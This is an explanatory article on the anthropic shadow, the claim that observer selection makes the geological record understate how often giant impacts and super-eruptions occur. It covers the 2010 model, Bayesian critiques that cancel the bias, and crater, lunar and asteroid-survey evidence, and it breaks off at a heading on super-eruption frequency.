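# The anthropic shadow and estimates of how often large asteroid impacts and super-eruptions occur

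## The argument that survivors undercount catastrophes

The anthropic shadow is the range of past catastrophes that observers could not find in their own history, because any one of them would have prevented those observers from existing. The phrase also refers to the claim that anyone who estimates the rate of giant asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions from the geological record will underestimate it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, named the effect in 2010. Their claim affects how much a long and fairly quiet past should reassure people about natural threats to human survival.

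Estimates of how often rare disasters occur mostly come from counting past ones. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) used a database of eruptions over the past 100,000 years. Their simplest estimate for each size class is the number of recorded eruptions divided by the number of years over which the record looks complete. They were careful about eruptions missing from the database, since an old eruption may have left no surviving trace, or none that anyone has found yet. Better fieldwork can fill some of these gaps. But if an eruption 100,000 years ago had wiped out the ancestors of everyone now alive, there would be no geologists to record it.

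### Evidence that comes through a filter

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) introduces the general problem with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a net, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold anything smaller, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish. Stock markets are a closer analogy to catastrophes. The best long-run data on share prices come from the American and British exchanges, which have traded without a break for more than a century. Wars, revolutions and currency collapses destroyed exchanges elsewhere, so an investor who uses only the unbroken records studies only countries that were lucky.

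An observation selection effect arises because only some outcomes leave anyone able to observe them, not because an instrument or archive filters the data. For example, the evolution of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily on planets like ours, because every observer will come from a planet where it arose, however rare such life is. Bostrom imagines polling all the intelligent species in the cosmos by telepathy. Each would answer that intelligent life evolved on its planet, but their answers would give no reason to think that this happens often, as long as it would have happened somewhere whether it was common or rare.

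Ćirković and his co-authors quantify this kind of reasoning with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule takes the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), multiplies it by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence (the likelihood), and divides by the overall probability of the evidence. The result is the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures. A randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying that year. People aged 75 or older made up 57% of those who died and 6% of the whole population, so learning that the person was that old makes death about 9.4 times as probable and raises the chance to 8.2%.

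### One catastrophe

The model that later work builds on first appeared in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Ćirković was arguing against supporters of the "rare Earth" view, who held that Earth had experienced just the right amount of catastrophe, enough to clear room for new kinds of animal but not enough to end complex life, and that few planets would be so fortunate. He answered that observers anywhere must find a history of that sort behind them, whatever is normal for planets in general. He set out the model again in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and it opens the argument of *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), published in *Risk Analysis*.

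Take one stretch of the past and one type of catastrophe. Let P be the objective chance that the catastrophe occurs in that stretch, and Q the chance that the line leading to us survives it. Q covers more than bare survival: a disaster that spared our ancestors but pushed evolution off the path to humans counts as a failure too. The evidence, E, is that we exist now. The model treats P and Q as constant, and it assumes that we would certainly be here if no catastrophe had happened. The likelihood of our existence is therefore 1 without the catastrophe and Q with it. Bayes's theorem gives

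P(catastrophe | E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happened and the lineage survived. The denominator adds the chance, 1 − P, that it never happened. If the catastrophe is possible but not certain, and Q is less than 1, the result is smaller than P, because only histories with a catastrophe lose observers.

"Anthropic Shadow" uses the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that produced a super-eruption (one that ejects about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material or more) some 74,000 years ago. It assumes an even chance of one such eruption per million years of human evolution, P = 0.5, and a one-in-ten chance that humans survive it, Q = 0.1. Among a thousand Earths over the same million years, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and humans would survive on 50 of them. People would then live on 550 Earths,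 and geologists would find the deposit on only 50 of those. The probability of an eruption given that we exist is therefore 50/550, or 1/11, although the actual probability is 1/2.

To measure the gap, Ćirković divided the one figure by the other and called the result the overconfidence parameter, η (the Greek letter eta):

η = P / P(catastrophe | E) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

For the Toba case η is 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues take this to mean that the true probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times the initial estimate. A value of 1 would mean no distortion at all, and the further η rises above 1, the less the past is worth as a guide. The formula gives these values for other choices of P and Q:

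| Chance of the catastrophe (P) | η if Q = 0.5 | η if Q = 0.1 | η if Q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 9.91 | 99.01 |

Down each column, the distortion grows as the event gets rarer, then levels off. When P is close to 0, the numerator is close to 1, so η approaches 1/Q. If our line would survive a rare catastrophe one time in a hundred, the record understates the catastrophe's probability by a factor of about 100. When the catastrophe is nearly certain to occur, almost every surviving line has lived through one, and the record is close to the truth. This is a problem for the study of extreme risks, because the events that matter most there are both rare and deadly.

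Along the rows, η grows without limit as Q falls towards 0. At Q = 0, the probability of finding the catastrophe in our past is zero, whether it occurs once in a thousand years or once in a trillion. For events of that kind, Ćirković and colleagues write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Their chief example is the collapse of the physical vacuum, which would destroy the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers should expect to find themselves on a planet that has so far escaped cosmic disasters, however often these happen.

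The algebra reflects an asymmetry between past and future. A catastrophe large enough to end humanity could happen tomorrow, but even without geological evidence, nobody could expect to find that one happened yesterday. In *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, Ćirković (2008) argued that uniformitarianism, the geological doctrine that slow processes still at work today explain the Earth's past, had lulled many scientists into a false sense of security about the future.

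### Many catastrophes

One yes-or-no event is a crude stand-in for the history of a planet, so the 2010 paper also sketches a version with many chances for disaster. Divide the past into N slots. In each slot a disaster occurs with chance α (alpha), and any disaster that occurs is lethal with chance β (beta), so that β does the work of 1 − Q in the simpler model. Write k for the number of disasters in the record, and O for the fact that an observer exists, which requires that none of the k was lethal. Then

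P(k, O | α, β) = C(N,k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

C(N,k) is the number of ways to place k disasters among N slots. The terms in α give the chance that disasters fall in those k slots and no others, and the last term is the chance that the line survives all k.

Adding this up over every possible k gives the chance that there are any observers at all. The paper leaves the sum as it stands, but the binomial theorem reduces it to something simple:

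P(O | α, β) = (1 − αβ)^N

The chance of a lethal disaster in each slot is α times β, and observers exist only if the line gets through all N slots without one. Ćirković and colleagues suggest picturing a large set of Earth-like planets, each with its own level of hazard. The formula then gives the density of observers, and planets where disasters are both common and deadly have hardly any.

With the Toba values (α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and N = 4), a thousand planets would average two disasters each over the four slots if life always survived. But observers remain on only about 92 of them. Of these planets, 62 or 63 have had no disaster, 25 have had one, and about four have had two or more. Even with a perfect geological record, most geologists on the surviving planets would report that their world was safe. The average number of disasters on these planets is 4/11, or about 0.36, so the underlying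 rate is again 5.5 times the observed one.

The authors also reason in the other direction, from a record to the hazard behind it. They start from a flat prior, which makes every combination of α and β between 0 and 1 equally probable. The probability that an observer exists and finds k disasters is then 1/[(1 + k)(1 + N)]. Dividing by it gives the posterior density for the two unknowns:

P(α, β | O, k) = (1 + k)(1 + N) C(N,k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

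(The published equation inverts the factor in front.) If the record holds no disasters, the term in β drops out, and observers have learned nothing about how deadly a disaster would be. Each disaster that their lineage has survived makes a high β less probable. The paper presents only this sketch and a plan to simulate large numbers of worlds. It leaves open how far it makes sense to divide the past into slots, but the hazard levels among survivors were already expected to be "strongly biased".

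### What nature sets and what the record holds

Risk analysts use the geological record to estimate how many events of each size occur per million years. Ćirković and colleagues call the resulting distribution "a posteriori". They contrast it with the "a priori" distribution, which is the underlying probability of such events, regardless of what happened to occur on one planet. (The term doesn't refer to a person's prior beliefs.) Forecasts need the a priori distribution, but the record supplies only the a posteriori one. For impacts, the a priori distribution depends on the asteroids and comets that cross Earth's orbit, while the a posteriori one is based on craters and shocked glass. For super-eruptions, the a priori distribution depends on volcanic hot spots and their activity, while the a posteriori one is based on calderas, ash layers and ice cores.

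Estimating the true frequency of catastrophes from the geological record requires several corrections. Erosion removes old craters, and inferring an impactor's size from its crater requires assumptions about its density, its speed and the kind of rock it struck. Researchers routinely make these adjustments. The 2010 paper argues that one more correction is needed, because even a record with every ordinary gap filled would still be drawn only from histories that allow observers.

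"Anthropic Shadow" includes a diagram of which events are missing. The horizontal axis is time, from the formation of the Earth to the present, and the vertical axis is severity. A boundary slopes downwards from left to right. Catastrophes below it are compatible with our being here now, and the region above it is the anthropic shadow. The boundary need not be a straight line, but it generally slopes downwards because life needs time to recover. A larger catastrophe leaves the planet unfit for observers for longer, so it must have happened longer ago for observers to exist today.

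A footnote in the paper repeats a half-joking speculation that some dinosaurs might in time have become intelligent. If they had, the impact of 65 million years ago would have killed every observer then alive. It would probably also have left the Earth unable to produce new ones two million years later, since recovery from mass extinctions seems to take tens of millions of years. It did not prevent observers from evolving by one million years ago. The blog post *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* gives rough figures for how larger disasters are ruled out over longer periods: our existence rules out a large disaster in the last few thousand years, a very large one in the last ten thousand, a huge one in the last million, and a planet-destroying one at any time.

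So a search for traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, an example from Ćirković's popular essay, must find nothing. For an object 100 kilometres across, "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) extends the blank to roughly the past 545 million years, the age of abundant animal fossils. It reports a possible trace of the sloping boundary in a plot of known craters by size and age. It also argues that the blank region is not evidence of how often such objects arrive. Fitting a curve to the recorded impacts and extending it into the shadow will give a rate that is too low, and giant impactors could be a real threat without having left any mark in our recent past.

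### Which hazards fall under the argument

Ćirković and colleagues do not apply this to every danger. They give three conditions for a downward bias in the estimated probability of a hazard:

- It could have destroyed our species or its predecessors.
- It is sufficiently uncertain.
- Estimates of its frequency rest largely on records from the Earth.

The argument covers asteroid and comet impacts, super-eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (the most energetic cosmic explosions known), and extremely strong solar flares. It excludes most man-made dangers, because there is no long record of events such as nuclear wars from which to estimate a rate.

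Hazards differ most on the last condition. A passing star or black hole could tear the Earth from its orbit, and on this argument our survival so far is no evidence that such encounters are rare. But astronomers know roughly how many stars of each mass there are in the Sun's neighbourhood, and because that knowledge doesn't come from the Earth's history, estimates based on it are almost free of the anthropic shadow. Supernovae are an intermediate case, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies similar to our own. The Moon should help with estimates of impacts, because its surface erodes far more slowly than the Earth's. But according to "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), nobody could yet date enough lunar craters, and most of the large ones date from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago.

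The paper has no such outside check for super-eruptions, which it describes as perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe that starts on Earth. Massive volcanism may have triggered the extinction 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species on land and in the sea. Some researchers think the Toba super-eruption nearly drove humans extinct.

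## Whether the probability argument holds

Critics of the anthropic shadow accept the algebra of the 2010 model, which shows that if the true rate of catastrophes is fixed, survivors will on average find fewer of them in their past than an outsider would predict from that rate. But a geologist has to estimate the rate from the record, and she also knows that her lineage has survived. Survival is more probable where catastrophes are rare, so this knowledge should lower her estimate. The critics argue that this adjustment exactly cancels the bias in the record, so she can treat the record like any other count.

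Thomas (2024) develops the objection most fully in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Toby Crisford and Jessica Taylor had reached the same conclusion in online posts in 2022 and 2023. None of Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom appears to have replied in print.

### A catastrophe that kills nobody

Crisford imagines a planet where some catastrophe strikes at random and never kills anyone, but each time has a fixed chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants could copy the 2010 paper's argument and say that planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, so their own count must be too low because their sky is blue.

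The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Once the inhabitants have counted their catastrophes, the chance of a blue sky depends only on that count and on how often a catastrophe changes the colour, so the colour gives no further information about the rate of catastrophes. If they correct their count for the blue-sky bias, they must also correct for a blue sky being more probable when catastrophes are rare, and the two corrections cancel out.

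So if the anthropic shadow is real, it must depend on something unique to non-existence. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) denies that non-existence is special, because the same reasoning applies to any entities that have passed through an uncertain selection process, whether or not they are observers.

### From a coin to a supervolcano

Thomas looks for the peculiarity by starting from a case that nobody finds puzzling and changing one feature at a time.

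In Ordinary Coin, Jacob flips a coin many times to find out its chance of landing heads. His result is most probable if that chance equals the observed frequency of heads, and the more flips he makes, the less probable the result is on any other value by comparison. With enough flips, he should be confident that the chance is close to the observed frequency.

Barking Dog adds Jacob's dog, Gemma, who barks at each head with a known probability. She stays silent throughout. If Q is the chance that she doesn't bark at a given head, and there were h heads, the probability of silence is Q^h. This probability doesn't depend on the coin's bias once h is known, so her silence gives Jacob no reason to change his estimate.

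The example called "The Martians" replaces heads with super-eruptions on Earth, and barks with fatal ones. Jill lives on Mars, which faces no such danger. She studies the Earth's record and finds that eruptions have occurred with a certain frequency and that none was fatal. Unlike heads and barks, the eruptions affect how many people ever live. Thomas thinks this makes no difference to Jill's estimate, though that step depends on an assumption about chances that some philosophers reject.

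In Supervolcano, Jack studies the record on Earth while Jill lives on another planet. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. But the two can share every impersonal fact about the history of both planets, and the only relevant difference is that each knows which person they are. Whatever the rate of eruptions, their shared evidence leaves open exactly those two identities, which Thomas treats as equally likely. Jack therefore learns nothing about the rate from learning that he is Jack, so he can trust the observed frequency if Jill can.

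### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues took the 5.5 in their Toba example as the factor by which survivors underestimate the true probability. Thomas argues that it measures something else. Suppose Jack already knows that P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, as in that example. Since no eruption was fatal, he should expect to find eruptions in about one past period in eleven, rather than one in two. The overconfidence parameter η, which is 5.5 here, is the ratio of the chance he knows to the frequency he should expect to find, so it doesn't show what chance he should infer from a frequency he has found.

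The mistake is easy to make because part of the reasoning is right. If Jack takes his survival for granted and then learns that eruptions occurred in one period in eleven, this is strong evidence that P is near 1/2, the value at which survivors would most often see that frequency. But his survival had already given him strong evidence that P was close to 0. Thomas compares ignoring that earlier evidence to base-rate neglect in medicine. A negative result from a good test is strong evidence against a disease, but a patient who was almost certain to have it before the test can still be likely to have it.

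Some numbers show how the two pieces of evidence combine. Say the record covers 11 periods, Q is 0.1, and there was one eruption, which our line survived. Compare the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11:

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
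| Survival and one eruption together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| One eruption, ignoring lethality | 0.54% | 38.6% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row shows the bias that the 2010 paper identified, which favours the higher rate by a factor of 3.9. The first row favours the lower rate by a factor of 281, so together the two rows favour the lower rate by a factor of 72. Treating the eruptions as coin flips and ignoring that they could kill gives exactly the same result.

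If there were a million planets, half with each rate, then after 11 periods about 19,300 of the lower-rate planets would have survivors and exactly one eruption on record, compared with about 270 of the higher-rate planets. Geologists on those 270 planets who estimated the rate at 1/11 would be badly wrong and unable to find out. But a geologist who knows only that her planet has one eruption on record should conclude that she is probably not on one of them.

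She still has to combine these odds with what she believed beforehand, as she would with a coin. If plate tectonics or the study of magma had already led her to consider the higher rate 72 times as probable as the lower one, she would consider the two rates equally probable after seeing the record.

The many-event formula in the 2010 paper leads to the same place. For k disasters in N slots, it splits into one part for α, the chance of a disaster in each slot, and one for β, the chance that a disaster is lethal:

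P(k, O | α, β) = [C(N,k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k)] × [(1 − β)^k]

The first bracket is the ordinary formula for coin flips. Start with a uniform prior for α and another for β, with neither depending on the other, and the posterior splits in the same way:

- for α, the density is (N + 1) C(N,k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k)
- for β, the density is (k + 1)(1 − β)^k

The most probable value of α is k/N, the observed frequency, and its average is (k + 1)/(N + 2). For one eruption in 11 periods, these are 1/11 and 2/13. Neither value depends on how lethal the disasters are.

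The inverted factor in the published posterior would give a total probability of 1/225 instead of 1 for N = 4 and k = 2, a case the paper plots. But the factor is constant, so it doesn't favour any value of α over another.

The result depends on the two priors being independent. Someone who believed that frequent eruptions tend to be mild could take several survived eruptions as a sign of mildness, and so raise her estimate of α a little. But Jacob could reason the same way about his dog, so this isn't an anthropic effect. When the record is empty, β drops out and the effect disappears.

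### Fishing nets, centenarians and certain death

Thomas argues that the apparent lesson of the coarse net, that evidence is worthless if it could not have come out otherwise, depends on how the net came to be coarse. Normally the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. But if the fisher knows that someone designed the net to hold every fish in this particular pond, the wide holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any.

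Thomas draws a similar contrast with diets. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is no evidence that the diet is healthy. If he picked ten people on the diet when they were young and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence. In both cases he ends up with ten centenarians, none of whom could have had a fatal heart attack by then. The evidence differs because in the first case he would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy.

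The two sides disagree most about catastrophes that nobody survives, where Q is 0. The 2010 paper held that history then gives no basis for confidence in any estimate. Thomas thinks that a long run without such a catastrophe should make Jack confident that P is close to 0, just as a thousand tails in a row would make him confident that a coin hardly ever lands heads. An estimate of exactly 0 would probably be too low, but only because a probability can't be lower than 0.

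The economist Philip Trammell made the same point, using rain as an example, in the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post that introduced Thomas's paper. If it has never rained somewhere, the past frequency of rain understates the chance of rain. Trammell recommends starting with a reasonable prior probability and lowering it as the dry spell goes on, and doing the same for extinction.

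### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, so the cancellation might hold under some rules and fail under others. The two best-known rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SSA, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from a chosen group of observers, the reference class, within the actual world. Under SIA, a person's existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

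Taylor tested both on the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence of how dangerous it was. Her model has only one inhabited world. Its hidden risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be high or low. Independently, it is equally likely to go through a cold war or not. A cold war has a 99% chance of killing everyone if the hidden risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. A billion people live before it, and another billion live afterwards unless everyone has died.

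SSA begins with a 50% probability of high risk. SIA begins with 43.6% because it gives less weight to worlds that lose half their people. Once someone learns that she is living after a cold war, every world that is still possible has two billion people, so the two rules agree. High-risk worlds had a 1% chance of surviving the cold war and low-risk worlds had a 90% chance. Survival is therefore evidence under both rules, giving odds of 90 to 1 in favour of low risk.

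The rules can still disagree when the remaining worlds differ in population. In one of Trammell's examples, the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and one observer lives in each year. If the world can last at most two years, an observer in the second year should put the probability of the higher risk at 36% under either rule. If a third year is possible, SIA still gives 36% but SSA gives 40%. The difference comes from the doomsday argument, according to which we are more likely to find ourselves early in history if few people will ever live. Both probabilities are still below the initial 50% because the world survived the first year.

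### What can be said for the shadow

The simplest defence is that one's own existence is never evidence for anything, because nobody could have observed their own non-existence. Accepting this would remove the first row of the table and leave only the 3.9 to 1 ratio in favour of the higher rate.

Crisford used a game of Russian roulette to argue against the principle that survival is no evidence. Of two guns, one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives, and must then play a second round with either gun. If her survival is no evidence of which gun she picked, she should have no preference between them. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000, so a player who wants to live should keep the same gun, contrary to the principle.

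Will Howard raised a subtler version of this defence in a comment on Rose's post. In his example, a player draws balls from a jar and loses as soon as one comes out red. A player who survives enough draws can choose between drawing again and taking a fixed 10% risk of losing. Everyone who reaches that choice has seen only safe draws, however dangerous the jar, so Howard argued that they should ignore those draws and keep their prior. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Most of the players who reach the choice have safe jars, and ordinary Bayesian updating already accounts for this.

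A better defence appeals to the large number of planets that may have life. If there are enough of them, some will have observers at our stage of development even if catastrophes are common, just as a researcher looking for centenarians can find some whatever their diet. Lukas Finnveden added a second planet to Trammell's two-year example, with the same unknown risk on both. SSA then gives the higher risk a probability of 39%, which approaches 41% as more planets are added. The probability returns to 50%, a complete anthropic shadow, only if the reference class is limited to people living in the second year.

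A reference class tied to a stage of history is a strange choice. Finnveden thought it would probably produce a real anthropic shadow, but neither he nor Trammell found any argument for using one in the 2010 paper. It is also unclear how to define the stage for the Earth. It could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after people started to speak. Bostrom himself, in *Anthropic Bias*, rejected the doomsday argument partly because it depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

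The defence also works only if the unknown rate is the same everywhere. If some planets are dangerous and others are safe, the survivors are mostly on safe ones, as in the example with a million planets, so survival is again evidence of a low rate, even with the narrow reference class. This matters for impacts and eruptions, whose rates depend on a planet's neighbourhood and interior. The defence applies better to vacuum decay, whose rate would presumably follow from physical laws that hold everywhere.

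The move from the dog to the Martians in Thomas's argument can be contested. It assumes that Jill, who knows who she is but hasn't yet seen the record, should assign an eruption a probability exactly equal to its known chance. Someone could hold instead that beliefs should match chances before a person even knows who they are. The two rules conflict when an outcome affects how many people live. If two worlds are equally probable, one with 10 people and the other with 100, then under the second rule learning "I am Jacob" favours the smaller world by ten to one. Eruptions that end a world early reduce the number of people who live in it, so on this view Jill should think them more probable than their known chance. Thomas finds it odd that ordinary reasoning about coins should depend on how many people a flip will bring into existence, but accepts that the choice is "bound to be one of the points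 of controversy".

But rejecting Thomas's rule would not restore the original argument. Finnveden pointed out that under SSA, Jack and Jill still reach the same answer if they use the same reference class and it treats them alike. Any bias that remains comes from the number of observers, and it affects a Martian who was never in danger just as much as an Earthling.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the shadow against the SIA form of the objection. He accepts that SIA is a strong argument against extreme claims, such as a vacuum collapse every 10,000 years, but thinks that a weaker bias remains, perhaps a factor of ten. One reason is that every habitable planet may face some danger. Impacts may have given the Earth its Moon and some of its water, so planets without asteroids may have no observers. Another is that dangerous planets may be more common than safe ones. If 10,000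 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and ten are perfectly safe, about 100 of the dangerous ones will survive, and most observers will live on those.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that survival is uninformative. Dangerous planets outnumbered safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at the start and by only 10 to 1 at the end, so survival shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 100, as the critics say it should. The final odds still favour a dangerous planet because the prior favoured one so heavily. Turchin also wants to restrict the reference class to "qualified observers" who can understand the anthropic shadow, and who have existed for only about 50 years. His case therefore depends on another narrow and disputed choice.

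His larger worry, which he calls anthropic fragility, is that if we have survived by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue and a small human action could set it off. His main example is runaway global warming, with a tipping point that doesn't appear in the record of past climates. The cancellation argument undermines the inference from survival to "long overdue", because that inference needs a strong anthropic shadow. But a more modest warning doesn't depend on the shadow. If people change the climate in an unprecedented way, its long natural stability is limited evidence about what will happen next.

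## What craters, telescopes and volcanic deposits show

Researchers can partly test whether the Earth's record understates a hazard by using evidence that would exist whether or not our ancestors had survived. If giant impacts were much more common than the Earth's craters suggest, lunar craters and telescope surveys of asteroids still in orbit should reveal the difference. Super-eruptions are harder to check because the only record of them is on the Earth, where they could have wiped out our ancestors.

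### The empty corner of the crater plot

One set of data in the 2010 paper might show the shadow directly. Ćirković and colleagues plotted the sizes of known craters in the Earth Impact Database against their ages and found almost no large, recent ones. The only clear exception was Chicxulub, the Mexican crater formed 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs went extinct. They warned that many crater ages are poorly known.

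A reader of *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* redrew the plot and found even less sign of a shadow. The new plot had a crater in the corner that had been empty, and mid-sized craters were, if anything, more common in recent periods, perhaps because newer craters have better records. There was a mild hint of a shadow in the period since Chicxulub, but it depended mostly on the three biggest craters.

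Large impacts are so rare that the corner could easily be empty by chance. In *NEOMOD* (2023), a model of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's orbit), the average object has a 0.15% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years. If the population stays the same size, each object adds about 0.1 to the expected number of impacts over 66 million years. Astronomers know of only a handful of near-Earth asteroids as large as the Chicxulub asteroid, which was roughly 10 kilometres wide.

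If impacts arrive at random and λ (lambda) is the expected number, the chance of none is e^(−λ). Among planets where the line leading to observers survives, the chance rises to e^(−λQ), because planets that suffered impacts are more likely to have dropped out. The table gives both figures for a gap of 66 million years, with Q set at 0.1 as in the Toba example:

| Chicxulub-scale bodies near the Earth | Average time between impacts | Chance of no impact in 66 million years | Same chance among survivors, if Q = 0.1 |
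|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 million years | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 167 million years | 67% | 96% |
| 10 | 67 million years | 37% | 91% |
| 30 | 22 million years | 5% | 74% |

With four such bodies, a gap this long is the most likely outcome even without a shadow. A shadow would make it only 1.4 times as probable, so the gap is hardly evidence of one. Without a shadow, the chance of such a gap would fall to one in twenty only if there were about 30 such bodies. These figures are rough, because the model covers objects only up to a few kilometres wide and the largest asteroids may not have average orbits. Eros and Ganymed, two of the biggest, don't currently cross the Earth's orbit.

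### What erosion and burial remove

Erosion can also produce a plot in which more recent craters seem smaller. A crater's depth is about a tenth of its original width, so wearing away a few kilometres of rock destroys most craters and leaves only the largest. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, argue that this happened around 650 to 720 million years ago, when glaciers scraped kilometres of rock off the continents during the "Snowball Earth" ice ages. Hardly any older craters remain, but those that do include Sudbury in Canada and Vredefort in South Africa, which are about two billion years old and were originally more than 130 kilometres wide. Erosion, rather than observer selection, therefore explains why the oldest part of the plot contains such large craters.

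Since then, erosion seems to have done much less damage in the stable continental interiors, where most of the known large craters lie. Part of the evidence is that many kimberlite pipes, which are carrot-shaped volcanic structures one to two kilometres deep, survive there. Most of these regions have therefore probably lost less than a kilometre of rock. A crater 20 kilometres wide starts about two kilometres deep, so it should still be there. Mazrouei and colleagues also found no sign that, among craters wider than this, smaller ones disappear faster than larger ones.

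Some craters are also buried under later sediment, so geologists have to detect them through geophysical anomalies and then drill. Nobody knows exactly which areas have been searched adequately. These gaps affect craters from harmless impacts just as much as craters from dangerous ones.

### The Moon as a control

The same population of asteroids strikes the Earth and the Moon, but lunar craters last for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues doubted that this helped much, partly because few lunar craters had reliable dates. They also pointed out that counting craters by size gives only an average over time, which is misleading if the number of impactors varies.

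Mazrouei and colleagues answered part of this objection by dating 111 lunar craters at least 10 kilometres wide, nearly all of them from the past billion years. A large impact throws out boulders, which tiny impacts and daily temperature changes gradually break up, so younger craters are rockier. Boulders stay warm through the lunar night while the surrounding soil cools, so the team could measure rockiness with a heat sensor on a NASA orbiter. They calibrated the ages against nine craters dated by other methods.

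They concluded that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 4.7. The 38 terrestrial craters at least 20 kilometres wide show a similar rise. If Earth's record had lost a large share of its recent impacts, the two histories should differ. But most of these craters came from asteroids too small to threaten our lineage, so the match is better evidence against ordinary losses than against an anthropic shadow.

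The rise is disputed. Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019) argued in *Comment on "Earth and Moon impact flux increased"*, published in *Science*, that erosion could explain the trend on the Earth and that the lunar trend might come from the calibration. Glass beads from lunar impacts once seemed to support the rise independently, but later work on the samples has made that evidence less clear, according to *Early Bombardment of the Moon* (2023).

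A second dating method supports the rise. In *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets*, Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2026) dated large craters by counting the small craters that have accumulated on top of them. They found a two- to threefold increase about 300 million years ago. Bottke also worked on the 2019 study. The method assumes that small impacts have arrived at a constant rate for three billion years, but its ages for two craters agree with dates from Apollo samples. The same counts show a burst of large impacts about 800 million years ago, which Bottke and colleagues attribute to the break-up of an asteroid at least 100 kilometres wide. A long-run average can therefore differ from today's rate simply because the rate changes.

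The Moon is too small a target for its craters to provide a reliable rate for the largest impacts. Bottke and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the Earth receives about 20 impacts for each one of similar size on the Moon. If Chicxulub-scale bodies hit the Earth every 167 million years, one would hit the Moon about every three billion years. Estimates of how often impacts of that size occur have to come from smaller craters or from the asteroids themselves.

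### Counting the asteroids

In a footnote, Ćirković and colleagues conceded that telescope searches had become more important than craters for estimating the impact hazard. Telescope surveys also have a selection problem, because they miss small, dark and distant objects. Modellers correct for this by simulating a population of asteroids, calculating which ones a telescope would have detected, and adjusting the population until the simulated detections match the real ones. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) calculates the catalogue's completeness by dividing the number of known objects by the model's estimate of how many exist.

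In *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023), Grav, Mainzer and colleagues counted more than 32,000 known near-Earth objects and estimated that surveys had found about 38% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres. Large asteroids are much easier to see, and astronomers have found well over 90% of those wider than a kilometre. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025), a forecast of what the Vera C. Rubin Observatory will discover, takes its near-Earth population from the NEOMOD3 model. That population includes 6.1 million objects at least 10 metres wide, so most of those still to be found are small.

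Our survival has almost no effect on these counts. A near-Earth asteroid has a 0.15% chance of hitting the Earth per million years, so very few of those that were nearby a million years ago have hit it since. Even if every impact had been fatal, survivors would see practically the same asteroid population as anyone else. A survey measures the present impact rate, which is the one that matters for a forecast, rather than the average over geological time.

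Dark comets are a possible exception. Ćirković and colleagues thought there was a faint chance that large impactors with very dark surfaces had gone almost unnoticed, so that we could learn of them only from the traces of past impacts. Comets that spend nearly all their time in the outer solar system are also missing from catalogues of nearby objects. But a large dark population would have left craters on the Moon as well as the Earth, so our survival would not hide its effects. NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope will search in infrared, which makes dark objects easier to detect because they absorb sunlight and give off heat.

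### How often super-eruptions happen

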